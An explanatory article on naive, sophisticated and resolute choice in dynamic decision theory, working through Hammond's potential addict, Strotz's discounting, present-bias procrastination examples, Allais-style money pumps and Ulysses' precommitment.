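# Naive (myopic) choice: adopting plans that your future self will abandon

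## What is naive choice, and how does it differ from sophisticated and resolute choice?

Naive choice is a mistake in planning. A naive chooser adopts whichever plan looks best now and starts on it, without asking whether they will still want to carry it out when the time comes. The standard example is the potential addict, which the economist Peter Hammond published in 1976. Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. What they would like most is to take it for a while and stop before it does any harm. Failing that, they would rather leave the drug alone than become an addict. Here are some made-up numbers for how much the person values each outcome before starting:

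- *a*, take the drug and stop in time: 10
- *c*, refuse the drug: 5
- *b*, take the drug and become addicted: 0

But anyone who starts taking this drug wants to continue. Once they have taken it, *c* is no longer possible, and they now prefer *b* to *a*, the only other outcome left.

Theorists draw such problems as a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events in which each path ends in an outcome. The addict's tree has two choice points and no chance events:

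```
first choice ─┬─ take the drug ── second choice ─┬─ stop ─────── a (10)
              │                                  └─ continue ─── b (0)
              └─ refuse ──────────────────────────────────────── c (5)
```

A plan specifies what to choose at every choice point one might reach. Lotito points out in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that when there are no chance events, each plan corresponds to a single path, so the potential addict has three plans, one for each outcome. If the drug could, by chance, turn out to be strong or weak, a plan would have to cover both cases, for instance "stop after a week if it is strong and after a month if it is weak".

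### Three ways through the tree

The naive chooser sees that *a* is worth the most of the three plans and takes the drug, intending to stop. At the second choice they prefer to continue, so they do. They end up with *b*, the outcome they had ranked last, when refusing the drug would have given them 5. Neither step looked wrong at the time, because taking the drug was the first move of the best plan, and continuing was the better remaining option by the tastes they had by then.

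A sophisticated chooser predicts their later choices and picks the best plan among those they will in fact follow. They start from the end of the tree and predict that they will continue at the second choice point, which rules out *a*. That leaves *b* at 0 and *c* at 5, so they refuse the drug. In a longer tree, they would work out the last choice, treat it as fixed, and then do the same for each earlier choice in turn. They do better than the naive chooser but get only half of what *a* was worth to them.

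The resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it, even when they would otherwise prefer to deviate. They also foresee that they will want to continue taking the drug, but they resolve to stop, take it, and then do stop, for a value of 10. They treat the evaluation made at the start as "dispositive" of later ones, a phrase Lotito quotes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, meaning that it settles the matter even if a new craving arises.

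The naive and the resolute chooser make the same first move for the sake of the same outcome, so an onlooker could not tell them apart until the second choice. But the resolute chooser foresaw the temptation and is able to act against it. That ability is a big assumption. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes psychological feasibility as a fundamental problem for resolute choice, and addiction is about the hardest test of it. Addiction may also be an unfair test, because defenders of resolute choice typically have in mind people with unorthodox preferences about risk, rather than people whose desires have been transformed along the way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). So the resolute chooser gets the 10 in this example only if they are able to stop.

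Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, later described the tree as having, in effect, two people in it, one at each choice point, with different tastes. The naive chooser doesn't notice the second person. The sophisticated chooser works out how the second person will respond and acts accordingly, like a player in a game. McClennen's resolute chooser instead reaches what McClennen, quoted in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, calls a "cooperative arrangement" between present and future selves.

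### Where the mistake lies

The naive chooser's mistake is to treat *a* as available when their own later choice rules it out. Liking *a* best is not a mistake, and neither is the change of taste itself. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person who finds that their present and later wishes conflict, so long as they take that prospect into account.

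A little notation makes this exact. Let $P$ be the set of all plans in the tree, let $F$ be the set of plans the person would actually carry out, and let $V_0$ be the value they put on each plan at the start. Then:

- the naive chooser picks the plan in $P$ with the highest $V_0$;
- the sophisticated chooser picks the plan in $F$ with the highest $V_0$.

For the potential addict, $P = \{a, b, c\}$ and $F = \{b, c\}$. The naive chooser therefore picks *a*, which is worth 10 but which they will not carry out, while the sophisticated chooser picks the best plan they will carry out, which is worth 5. The resolute chooser also aims at the best plan in $P$, but because they are able to stop, *a* is in $F$ for them and they can carry it out. Naivety is harmless when the best plan in $P$ is also in $F$, since the naive and sophisticated choosers then pick the same plan. A person who would have no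 trouble stopping therefore loses nothing by failing to ask whether they would.

The naive chooser mistakenly treats a tree with two choice points as though it had only one. If the person could select *a*, *b* or *c* once and for all at the start, selecting *a* would be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Ulysses, who has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing will make him want to stay with them forever. A naive Ulysses lists three options: have the crew tie him to the mast, sail free and stay with the Sirens, or sail free and carry on home. He likes the third best, so he gives no order to tie him up. But before the voyage he can choose only whether to be tied up or sail free. If he sails free, he will choose between staying and carrying on home later, under the influence of the song.

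In this telling, Ulysses knows what the song will do to him, but the naive version of him leaves that knowledge out of his reasoning. In other descriptions, the naive chooser doesn't recognise the conflict at all. The first neglects the conflict and the second is ignorant of it, but both make the same choice without checking whether they will follow through, and the definition of naive choice covers both.

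Naivety is different from time inconsistency, the condition that makes it harmful. Someone is time-inconsistent, or dynamically inconsistent as many economists call it, when the plan they think best today is not the one they will want to follow later, even though they have learned nothing unexpected. Addiction is one vivid case. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, gives two more, which are repeatedly putting a job off until tomorrow, and deciding in advance which risks to accept but changing one's mind as events play out. All three choosers in Hammond's example face the same reversal of preference at the second choice, but only the naive one has not prepared for it.

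There is a wrinkle here about what exactly is inconsistent. Taking the drug and then continuing is precisely what plan *b* requires, so somebody who watched only the moves would see a person competently carrying out plan *b*. The point is general, since any sequence of moves through a tree carries out some plan or other. The clash is between the naive chooser's behaviour and the plan they had in mind, as Hammond observes, and there need be no clash within the behaviour. (Confusingly, Hammond uses "dynamic consistency" for a weaker condition that even the naive addict satisfies. Most writers use it for a match between the plan a person adopts and the choices they go on to make.)

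### What naive choice is not

People often drop plans for good reasons. Suppose the person takes the drug, intending to stop after a month, then reads about a new trial showing that it is harmless. Continuing would be a sensible response to the news, and a careful planner might have included that contingency in the plan. In Strotz's account of time inconsistency, by contrast, people abandon yesterday's best plan even though their tastes have not changed unexpectedly and they have learned nothing new about the future.

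In Hammond's example, as Lotito retells it, the naive addict is certain beforehand that starting the drug means becoming an addict. Their strong craving at the second choice might seem like new information, but it confirms what they already had reason to expect. The case is less clear for someone who didn't know the drug was addictive, though it seems better to call that person misinformed than naive.

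Steady impatience also differs from naive choice, because a person can consistently care very little about the future and never break a plan. If the person in the example valued a life on the drug at 12, above everything else, both before and after starting, they would make the same two moves as the naive chooser, taking the drug and then continuing, but they would end up addicted as they had planned. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy built an economic model of such people in 1988. In this "rational addiction" model, as Gruber and Köszegi (2001) summarise it, people recognise that a good is addictive and consume it anyway when the gains exceed the costs, including the cost of future addiction.

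Strotz drew the same distinction when he chose the name "spendthrifts" for people who never resolve the conflict between their present and later wishes. He considered applying the name to anyone who gives less weight to the future because it is remote, but decided against it because such a person "may behave quite prudently". He also allowed that an inconsistent planner might spend more cautiously than a consistent but more impatient one. So how much somebody drinks, smokes or spends doesn't show whether they are naive.

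Finally, a person may gamble on their own willpower with open eyes. Suppose they think there is a probability $p$ that they will manage to stop. Taking the drug then has an expected value of

$$10p + 0(1-p) = 10p,$$

against a sure 5 for refusing, so taking it is the better bet whenever $p$ is above one half. (This is the first place where the sizes of the made-up numbers matter, and not just their order. If refusing were worth 9, $p$ would have to be above 0.9.) Someone who correctly puts $p$ at 0.6 and takes the drug has an expected value of 6. Four times in ten they will end up addicted, and this will be bad luck rather than naivety, because they counted that possibility before they started. Sophisticated choosers can reason in just this way when they are unsure what they will do later.

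The naive chooser, by contrast, acts as though $p$ were 1. If $p$ is actually 0.3, taking the drug is worth 3 in expectation, and they lose 2 by not estimating $p$ first. If $p$ is 0.8, they make the right choice, but only by luck. In Hammond's original example $p$ is 0, and they lose the full 5.

### Where the words come from

The ideas are older than the labels. Strotz's paper appeared in the 1955–56 volume of the *Review of Economic Studies*, so some writers date it to 1955 and others to 1956. Shefrin calls it the seminal article on changing utility functions. Strotz distinguished people who do not recognise the conflict between their present plan and their later behaviour from people who do. The second group can precommit, removing or penalising a future option now so that they keep to the plan later, or they can fall back on "consistent planning", choosing the best plan among those they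 will actually follow. Lotito credits Hammond's 1976 paper with renaming consistent planning "sophisticated" choice, although economists working on Strotz's problem were already writing of "sophisticated" solutions in 1973. Hammond also extended the idea from saving and consumption, where Strotz had developed it, to decision trees in general. McClennen added "resolute" choice in the 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, contrasting it with naive and sophisticated choice.

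Many of these writers say "myopic" where others say "naive". The word is a little misleading, because the naive addict looks all the way to the end of the tree and sees *a* there, but overlooks the person who will make the second choice. "Myopic" also has unrelated uses in economics. Kannai, Selden and Wei (2012), in *Characterizing Myopic Intertemporal Demand*, follow the economist Mordecai Kurz in calling a consumer's demand myopic when it depends on past and current prices but not on future ones. *Myopic Separability* mentions another sense, due to Brown and Lewis. Demand that is myopic in Kurz's sense need not involve any error. For consumers with certain preferences, a change in future prices has opposite effects on today's spending that cancel out, so they can ignore future prices and still choose the best plan open to them.

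## Why would a future self abandon the plan if nothing unexpected has happened?

The potential addict drops the plan because a drug has changed what they want. But people also drop plans to save money or finish a report when no drug is involved. One common cause is that people discount the future at an uneven rate, so a date gains importance relative to later ones as it approaches. Another is that a person can rank two gambles one way before a draw and the opposite way after it, even though what they want hasn't changed.

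### Why only a constant discount rate keeps plans stable

Strotz imagined a consumer with a fixed stock to use up between date 0 and date $T$. On any date $\tau$, the consumer values a path of consumption $C(t)$ at

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt,$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction felt at date $t$ and $\lambda$ is a discount weight. The weight depends on how far $t$ is from the present date $\tau$, and $\lambda(0)=1$. Strotz kept this separate from any importance the calendar date has in itself. Someone may look forward to champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, but that belongs in $u$ and stays put as the day approaches. Only the weight due to distance shifts with the present date, so only that weight can upset the plan.

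The best plan equalises the weighted benefit of a little more consumption at every date, since otherwise the consumer could gain by moving some from one date to another. What matters, then, is how much one date weighs relative to another. Strotz illustrated the consequence with the years 1956, 1957 and 1958:

1. In 1956, the next two years are one and two years away, so 1958 weighs $\lambda(2)/\lambda(1)$ as much as 1957.
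2. In 1957, the same two years are zero and one year away, so 1958 weighs $\lambda(1)/\lambda(0)$ as much as 1957.
3. The consumer will divide what is left as planned only if these two ratios are equal.
4. The same goes for every other pair of neighbouring years, so each extra year of delay has to multiply the weight by the same number $k$. Since $\lambda(0)=1$, this gives $\lambda(1)=k$, $\lambda(2)=k^2$ and in general $\lambda(t)=k^t$.

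This is discounting at a constant rate, which is enough to keep plans stable because moving the present date forward multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of paths unchanged. The size of $k$ doesn't matter, so even a very impatient person can keep to a plan.

Suppose instead that the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.4, and that utility is logarithmic, so the best plan spends in proportion to the weights. The consumer has \$190 and plans to spend \$100 in 1956, \$50 in 1957 and \$40 in 1958. In 1957 they have \$90 left, as expected. But 1957 now has weight 1 and 1958 has weight 0.5, so they spend \$60 rather than the planned \$50, and leave \$30 for 1958. The consumer has had no news, and their discount function is, in Strotz's words, "the old one shifted forward in time".

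The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the same reversal for a choice between a small reward and a larger, later one. The larger reward looks better from far off, but the small one's value rises steeply as it gets close and for a while exceeds the larger one's. This can't happen with a constant discount rate, because the wait between the two rewards always reduces the larger one's value by the same proportion.

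Strotz supposed that most people are born giving too much weight to the near future. He cited resolutions that begin "I resolve, starting next", and the US Army's custom of offering volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted. Recruits could have settled their affairs before enlisting, so he thought the furlough was meant to attract people who wanted army life but didn't want it to start yet. These anecdotes are only suggestive.

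### Present bias, week by week

Economists now mostly use a simpler weighting, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson took up in the 1990s. At date $t$ the person maximises

$$u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \cdots\right).$$

Here $\delta$ represents discounting at a constant rate, which Strotz showed does not make plans inconsistent. When $\beta$ is below 1, the person also has a present bias, which puts extra weight on whatever is immediate. The weights are $1, \beta\delta, \beta\delta^2$ and so on. The first step away from the present multiplies the weight by $\beta\delta$ and every later step multiplies it by $\delta$ alone, so all the inconsistency comes from the extra $\beta$ in the first step.

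*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February nearly everyone would pick the seven hours. With $\delta=1$, both dates are then discounted by the same factor $\beta$, which cancels. On April 1 the comparison is between 7 and $8\beta$, so anyone with $\beta$ below 7/8 puts the work off.

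The main example in "Doing It Now or Later" sets $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=1$. Someone must spend one of the next four Saturdays writing a report and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the cost of writing the report rises from 3 in week 1 to 5, 8 and then 13. The benefit comes later and is the same whichever week they choose. A time-consistent person, with $\beta=1$, writes the report in week 1, when the cost is lowest. A present-biased person counts today's cost in full and halves any later cost.

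| Week | Cost now | Naive: best later cost, halved | Naive choice | Sophisticated: cost if they wait, halved | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (week 2) | wait | 2.5 (week 2) | wait |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (week 3) | wait | 6.5 (week 4) | write |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (week 4) | wait | 6.5 (week 4) | would wait |
| 4 | 13 | none left | write | none left | would write |

The naive person expects each Saturday to write the report on the next one, and ends up missing the best film. We can work out the sophisticated column from the bottom up. In week 3, the sophisticated person would put the report off until week 4, so waiting in week 2 means a loss of 13. That counts as 6.5 in week 2, which is worse than losing 5 now, so they will write the report then. Knowing this, they can safely see the mediocre film in week 1.

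The same numbers can also represent rewards. The person has a coupon for one film and has to choose when to use it. A time-consistent person waits for the film worth 13 in week 4.

| Week | Reward now | Naive: best later reward, halved | Naive choice | Sophisticated: reward if they wait, halved | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (week 4) | wait | 2.5 (week 2) | use it |
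| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (week 4) | wait | 4 (week 3) | would use it |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (week 4) | use it | 6.5 (week 4) | would use it |
| 4 | 13 | none left | would use it | none left | would use it |

The naive person gets 8 and the sophisticated person gets 3. The sophisticated person knows they would give in at week 3, which makes waiting less attractive in week 2, and therefore in week 1 too. The naive person waits through the first two weeks only because they wrongly believe they will hold out for the fourth.

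Which outcome is "worse" can depend on whose preferences count, since the person's preferences differ from week to week. O'Donoghue and Rabin mostly judge by a long-run view that weighs all weeks equally. Here, even the impatient person of week 1 agrees with that verdict. They value the week-3 film at 4 after halving, compared with 3 for the film they are about to see, but they cannot make their week-2 self wait for it.

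In Hammond's tree, foresight could only help, because the later choice was the same whether or not the person had foreseen it. But when several choices lie ahead, a person's beliefs at each one affect what they do, so the plans a naive person would carry out can differ from those a sophisticated person would. The sophisticated person still picks the best of their own feasible plans, but that set of plans may be worse than the naive person's.

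A small present bias can do a lot of damage. Suppose $\beta=0.9$ and there are 21 weeks, with the cost of a task growing by 10% a week. A naive person always prefers to wait until next week, because $0.9\times1.1=0.99$ is less than 1, and so does the task in the last week at about 6.7 times the original cost. A sophisticated person never delays by more than a week, because a two-week delay is worse than doing the task now ($0.9\times1.21>1$). If a reward grows at the same rate, the sophisticated person takes it in week 1, while the naive person waits until week 20 and gets about 6.1 times as much. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that a slight present bias can severely hurt only naive people when costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

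When costs are immediate, they also show that sophisticated people always do at least as well as naive ones. When rewards are immediate, neither group always does at least as well as the other. For example, if a tempting film came with a large delayed cost, a sophisticated person could avoid that cost by seeing an earlier film instead.

Foresight can even make a biased person act earlier than an unbiased one. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has to write a paper over a weekend of televised sport, and Saturday is the best day to do it. The sophisticated person writes it on Friday night, even though the paper will be somewhat worse, because they predict that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday.

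Sometimes foresight changes only what a person expects to do. Collins's *Sophisticated present bias* describes a naive person and a sophisticated one who each choose between \$100 next week and \$110 the week after, and who can reconsider next week. With $\beta$ and $\delta$ both at 0.95, both take the \$100, but only the naive one expected to wait for the \$110.

### Are naive people spendthrifts?

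Strotz thought that a person who fails to recognise the conflict will "typically" be a spendthrift. This conflates having a present bias with being unaware of it.

Suppose someone has \$120 to spend over three periods, with logarithmic utility, $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=1$. An unbiased person would spend \$40 in each period. The naive person weights the periods 1, ½ and ½, so they spend \$60 now and plan to spend \$30 in each of the other two. When the second period comes, they weight the last two periods 1 and ½, so they spend \$40 and leave \$20 for the third.

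The sophisticated person knows that their next self will spend two thirds of whatever amount $S$ they hand on. They therefore value handing on $S$ at

$$\tfrac12\ln\left(\tfrac23S\right)+\tfrac12\ln\left(\tfrac13S\right)=\ln S+\text{constant}.$$

The naive person expects an even split and values it at $\tfrac12\ln(\tfrac12S)+\tfrac12\ln(\tfrac12S)$, which is also $\ln S$ plus a constant. The constants differ but don't affect the best choice of $S$, so both people save \$60 and then spend \$40 and \$20. Pollak proved in 1968 that the two make the same choices under logarithmic utility, whatever the discount weights are. According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, someone whose tastes never changed could have chosen the same spending path, even though the naive person revises their plan along the way.

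Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, extended Pollak's result to utility of the form $u(c)=c^{1-\theta}/(1-\theta)$. The curvature parameter $\theta$ measures how much the person dislikes uneven consumption, and $\theta=1$ is the logarithmic case. They proved that sophisticated people save at least as large a share of their wealth as naive people if and only if $\theta\ge1$. When plans are inconsistent and $\theta$ isn't exactly 1, the gap is strict until the last two periods, in which the two types spend the same share. For three periods with the same $\beta$ and $\delta$ as before, their formulas give these shares saved in the first period:

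| $\theta$ | Unbiased | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 66.7% | 33.3% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 58.6% | 58.9% |

Groneck and colleagues' proof uses Jensen's inequality, but a fairly direct argument also shows why the answer flips at $\theta = 1$. By today's standards, the next self will divide the savings badly, and only the sophisticated person knows it. Handing on $S$ is worth $a\,S^{1-\theta}/(1-\theta)$, where $a$ is positive and depends on the person, and it is worth less to the sophisticated person than to the naive one. If $\theta$ is below 1, the expression is positive, so a lower value means a smaller $a$. Each extra dollar saved then adds less value, and the sophisticated person saves less. If $\theta$ is above 1, the expression is negative, so a lower value means a larger $a$. Each extra dollar then adds more value, and the sophisticated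 person saves more. Roughly, a sophisticated person who hates lean periods saves extra to make up for the bad division, while one who minds them less prefers to spend the money now.

The same rule also holds for people who overweight the future, with $\beta$ above 1. Estimates of $\theta$ don't show which case is typical, since those cited by Groneck and colleagues range from about 0.5 in some work on finance to 2 or more in macroeconomics.

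The rule holds only if each self spends a fixed fraction of its wealth, however much it inherits. This is still the case when investment returns are random, but generally not when wages are uncertain or borrowing is limited. Today's saving then affects what fraction the next self will spend, and only a sophisticated person takes that into account. In Groneck and colleagues' three-period example with logarithmic utility, uncertainty about last-period income is enough to make the two types spend different amounts. The naive person spends 40.8% of expected lifetime income at the start, and the sophisticated person spends 41.0%. If the income shocks also persist from one period to the next and the person can't borrow, the figures become 30.0% and 31.1%.

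Strotz's generalisation therefore doesn't hold up as a claim about naivety. In the table above, present bias lowers the share saved by 8 to 36 percentage points, while naivety about it changes the share by at most 2.3 points, and not always downwards. Naive people do overspend relative to their own plans, which may be what Strotz mostly had in mind. He also noted that a discount function that rose with distance would produce misers, who keep saving for a purchase and postponing it.

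His evidence was weak in any case. It was mostly pay-day sprees and similar habits that he attributed to poorer Americans, and the writers he cited blamed those habits on the anxiety that comes with low and irregular income.

### When the plan depends on a draw

The second way to abandon a plan doesn't depend on discounting. It starts from a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, people choose between \$1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of \$1 million and a 10% chance of \$5 million. People most often choose the certain million in the first and the chance of \$5 million in the second.

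Expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability, is inconsistent with giving both answers. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first answer requires $u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)+0.89\,u(1)$, or $0.11\,u(1)>0.10\,u(5)$. The second requires the reverse, $0.11\,u(1)<0.10\,u(5)$.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned this into a problem about plans in 1968, as Lotito recounts. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 8:55 a person says what they will choose if they draw a white ball, at 9:00 they draw, and at 9:05 they choose. In the version that matters here, orange pays nothing:

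```
draw ─┬─ white (11%) ── choice ─┬─ sure ───── $1M
      │                         └─ gamble ─── $5M with chance 10/11, else nothing
      └─ orange (89%) ─────────────────────── nothing
```

At 8:55, planning on the gamble means a 10% chance of \$5 million, since 11% times 10/11 is 10%. Planning on the sure option means an 11% chance of \$1 million. Someone with Allais's preferences plans on the gamble. If they then draw a white ball, they must choose between a certain \$1 million and a gamble that might leave them with nothing. Many such people would now take the million, even though they have always preferred \$5 million to \$1 million and \$1 million to nothing. Drawing the white ball does give them new information, but they made the plan for exactly that event.

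Someone who would rather gamble even after drawing the white ball keeps to their plan in this tree, but abandons it if orange pays \$1 million. They then plan on the sure option, because it guarantees the million whichever ball comes out, but gamble when they draw white. Machina (1989) used a pair of trees like these to make the point in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*.

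This kind of inconsistency can guarantee that a naive person loses money. Suppose the person in the first tree has told a clerk to take the sure million if the ball is white, and the clerk charges \$100 for each change. At 8:55 they prefer the plan to gamble, and \$100 is a small price for a better shot at \$5 million, so they pay to switch. If the ball is white, they pay another \$100 to switch back.

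| Ball | Never switched | Switched as they went along |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | \$0 | −\$100 |
| White | \$1,000,000 | \$999,800 |

They are worse off whichever ball they draw. This is a version of a money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a series of trades that leaves someone with what they started with but less money. The classic money pump works on people whose preferences at a single moment are circular. Here the person's preferences can be orderly both before and after the draw, and they lose money because they pay to act on each set in turn. A sophisticated person would foresee the second switch, realise that the first \$100 buys nothing, and leave the instruction unchanged.

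Some theorists reject Allais's preferences altogether because of losses like this. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) mentions the charge that such people end up "making book against themselves", as if placing bets that together guarantee a loss. Machina replies that the argument assumes a choice partway through a tree should be made as if the rest of the tree had never existed. Following Hammond, Machina calls this principle consequentialism, while other writers call it separability. People with Allais's preferences already reject something very like it, since their ranking of the sure million and the gamble depends on what an orange ball would have paid. On Machina's view, a risk that someone has already run still counts afterwards, so a person holding a white ball can keep comparing a 10% chance of \$5 million with an 11% chance of \$1 million, take the gamble as planned, and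 never pay the second fee.

*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* calls this "quite compelling", and it does seem to show that Allais's preferences need not lead to a certain loss. But a person with a million dollars in front of them might not keep giving weight to the 89 balls they didn't draw. Anyone who stops doing so, and who doesn't foresee this at 8:55, will pay the clerk twice.

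## Is it better to plan around your future self, bind it, or hold to the plan?

It depends mainly on how likely a person is to keep to an unprotected plan, and on what it would cost to protect it. Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens and still get home to Ithaca, is a useful test case because he could try any of these remedies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the naive version of his decision as a choice among three acts:

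| Act | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Have the crew tie him to the mast | Home, with some humiliation |
| Sail free, then stay with the Sirens | Life on the island |
| Sail free, then carry on home | Home, with no humiliation |

He picks the third. A sophisticated Ulysses treats what he will do once he hears the song as something to predict, so the later choice moves from the rows to the columns:

| Act | Will choose the Sirens (probability 1) | Will choose Ithaca (probability 0) |
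|---|---|---|
| Have the crew tie him to the mast | Home, with some humiliation | Home, with some humiliation |
| Sail free | Life on the island | Home, with no humiliation |

Only the column with probability 1 counts, and Ulysses would rather be humiliated than spend his life on the island. He predicts that he will disobey and arranges things so that he can't. Precommitment is therefore one way of being sophisticated, as McClennen (1993) points out in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*.

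### What a bond is worth

Suppose there is also a longer route that avoids the island, and reuse the numbers from the potential addict: 10 for hearing the song and getting home, 5 for going the long way round, and 0 for staying with the Sirens. Let $k$ be the cost of the ropes, including the humiliation, and let $p$ be the probability that Ulysses would hold his course if he sailed free. His options are then worth:

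- $10-k$ if the crew ties him up;
- $10p$ if he sails free;
- 5 if he goes the long way round.

Using the ropes is better than taking the long way round if $k$, the payoff Ulysses gives up by using them, is below 5. As with the drug, sailing free is better than the long way round only if $p$, the probability that he holds his course, is above one half. The ropes are better than sailing free if $k<10(1-p)$, so if he would hold his course four times in five, he should use them only if $k$ is at most 2.

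Strotz thought that people bound themselves in this way all the time. His examples included insurance policies and Christmas Club savings accounts, whose low returns are otherwise hard to justify. He had his own salary paid over twelve months rather than nine, giving up interest he could have used. Some actors hired firms to manage their money. Strotz called joining the army "perhaps the supreme device open to most people", except possibly marrying to settle down. He expected people to regret these commitments at least briefly, since otherwise there would have been no point in making them.

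He was puzzled that people didn't precommit more often. His explanation was that they are unsure what they will want later and what opportunities they will have, so they are also willing to give something up to keep their options open. To add this to the example, suppose there is a probability $q$ that something goes wrong while Ulysses is tied up, such as the mutiny McClennen suggests, and he ends up with 0. The ropes are now worth $10(1-q)-k$, which beats the long way round only if $k<5-10q$. With $q$ at 0.2, $k$ must be below 3. With $q$ at 0.5, the ropes are no better than the long way round even if $k$ is 0.

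A binding commitment also serves the preferences of the present self, who may not be the wiser one. Strotz noted that people sometimes go into debt for an immediate pleasure, which commits their later selves to paying for it. He would have trusted people to plan their saving and spending for the rest of their lives, provided the plan didn't take effect for a couple of years.

### Planning backwards

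A sophisticated chooser who cannot bind their future self has to reason back from the last choice in the tree, a method called backward induction. If Ulysses has no rope, he predicts that he will stay on the island if he sails unbound, so he values that option at 0 and goes the long way round.

Planning around your future self works only as well as you can predict what that self will do. Suppose Ulysses has a 0.8 probability of holding his course but estimates it at 0.3. He takes the long way round, worth 5, instead of a gamble worth 8, so his pessimism leaves him 3 worse off. In a longer decision tree, a mistake about the last choice can also distort the forecast of every earlier choice.

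Even a perfect forecast can mean giving up a good plan. Lotito works through an example of McClennen's in which a person cares only about money throughout. They can take a ticket that pays \$2,401 with a 34% chance and \$1 otherwise, or they can enter a draw:

```
draw ─┬─ win (34%) ── choice ─┬─ sure ───── $2,400
      │                       └─ gamble ─── $2,500 with chance 33/34, else nothing
      └─ lose (66%) ─────────────────────── nothing
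```

At the start, this person's favourite plan is to enter and then gamble, which gives them a 33% chance of \$2,500. But if they win the draw, they will prefer the sure \$2,400. The naive chooser enters and takes the sure money if they win, which leaves them \$1 worse off than the ticket would have, whether they win or lose the draw. The sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes the ticket. The resolute chooser enters, and gambles if they win.

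If the sophisticated chooser had to choose before the draw between the sure money and the gamble, they could have their favourite plan. They lose it if they learn the result before choosing, so they would pay a little not to find out. Lotito reports that Machina counts this aversion to free information against sophisticated choice.

### McClennen's three conditions

In the 1990 book, McClennen breaks Hammond's defence of expected utility theory into separate requirements on choice over time, as *Rationality conditions on dynamic choice* (1990), one of its chapters, explains. Three of them matter here:

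- **Dynamic consistency:** the continuations a person finds acceptable at a later choice point are exactly those that belong to plans they found acceptable at the start.
- **Separability:** a person chooses partway through a tree as they would if the remaining options were all there had ever been.
- **Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence:** a plan is equally acceptable whether the person selects all of it at the start (the normal form) or has to make each choice as it comes (the extensive form).

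The person in the draw can't satisfy all of these. If they could select a whole plan at the start, they would select entering and gambling. Coincidence then makes that plan acceptable when they have to carry it out step by step, and dynamic consistency requires them to gamble if they win. But if somebody simply offered them the sure \$2,400 or the gamble, they would take the \$2,400, and separability requires them to do the same after the draw. So something has to go:

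| Chooser | Dynamic consistency | Separability | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |
| Sophisticated | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |
| Resolute | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps |

McClennen's 1993 paper confirms that the naive chooser departs from the adopted plan, the sophisticated chooser keeps to separability, and the resolute chooser violates it. The claim that the sophisticated chooser gives up coincidence comes from Lotito's account of McClennen's 1990 book. This fits the example, because the sophisticated chooser would select "enter and gamble" outright but rejects the same plan when they would have to carry it out themselves.

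### The case for being resolute

Decision theorists tell people to be sophisticated rather than naive because sophisticated choosers do better. McClennen argues that, by the same standard, people should be resolute rather than sophisticated. If using the ropes reduces the payoff by 2, a sophisticated Ulysses gets 8 and a resolute one gets 10. Resolute choosers also keep the freedom that a bond takes away, can still change the plan if they learn something new, and avoid the sure losses that naive choosers suffer. *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective*, another chapter of the 1990 book, argues that people who violate expected utility theory needn't suffer such losses unless they choose naively.

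But why would the later self cooperate? McClennen's answer is that resoluteness can leave both selves better off than a bond would. The philosopher Adrian Piper illustrates this in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up, and so considers having a dentist wire her jaw shut. Her two selves value the outcomes as follows:

| | Stick to the diet | Wire her jaw shut | Abandon the diet |
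|---|---|---|---|
| Irene when planning | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene when hungry | 3 | 1 | 5 |

A sophisticated Irene goes to the dentist, because 4 is better than 1. But both of her selves would rather she stuck to the diet without the wire. Piper suggests that the hungry Irene may stick to it out of gratitude and relief at having avoided the dentist.

This shows that both selves could gain from a deal, but not that the hungry Irene will honour it. By the time she is hungry, she has already escaped the wire, and abandoning the diet is worth 5 to her, while sticking to it is worth 3. If her gratitude is strong enough to reverse that preference, the numbers in her row are wrong, and a sophisticated Irene could have predicted that she would stick to the diet.

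### Can anyone choose against their own preference?

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same objection to resolute choice in general. It is hard to see what it would mean to choose freely against a preference that already takes everything into account. Suppose the person who wins the draw gambles because they care about honouring their earlier decision. Then we should describe the outcome of taking the sure money as "\$2,400 and a broken resolution", and they gamble because they prefer the gamble to that outcome. This makes them a sophisticated chooser who values keeping resolutions.

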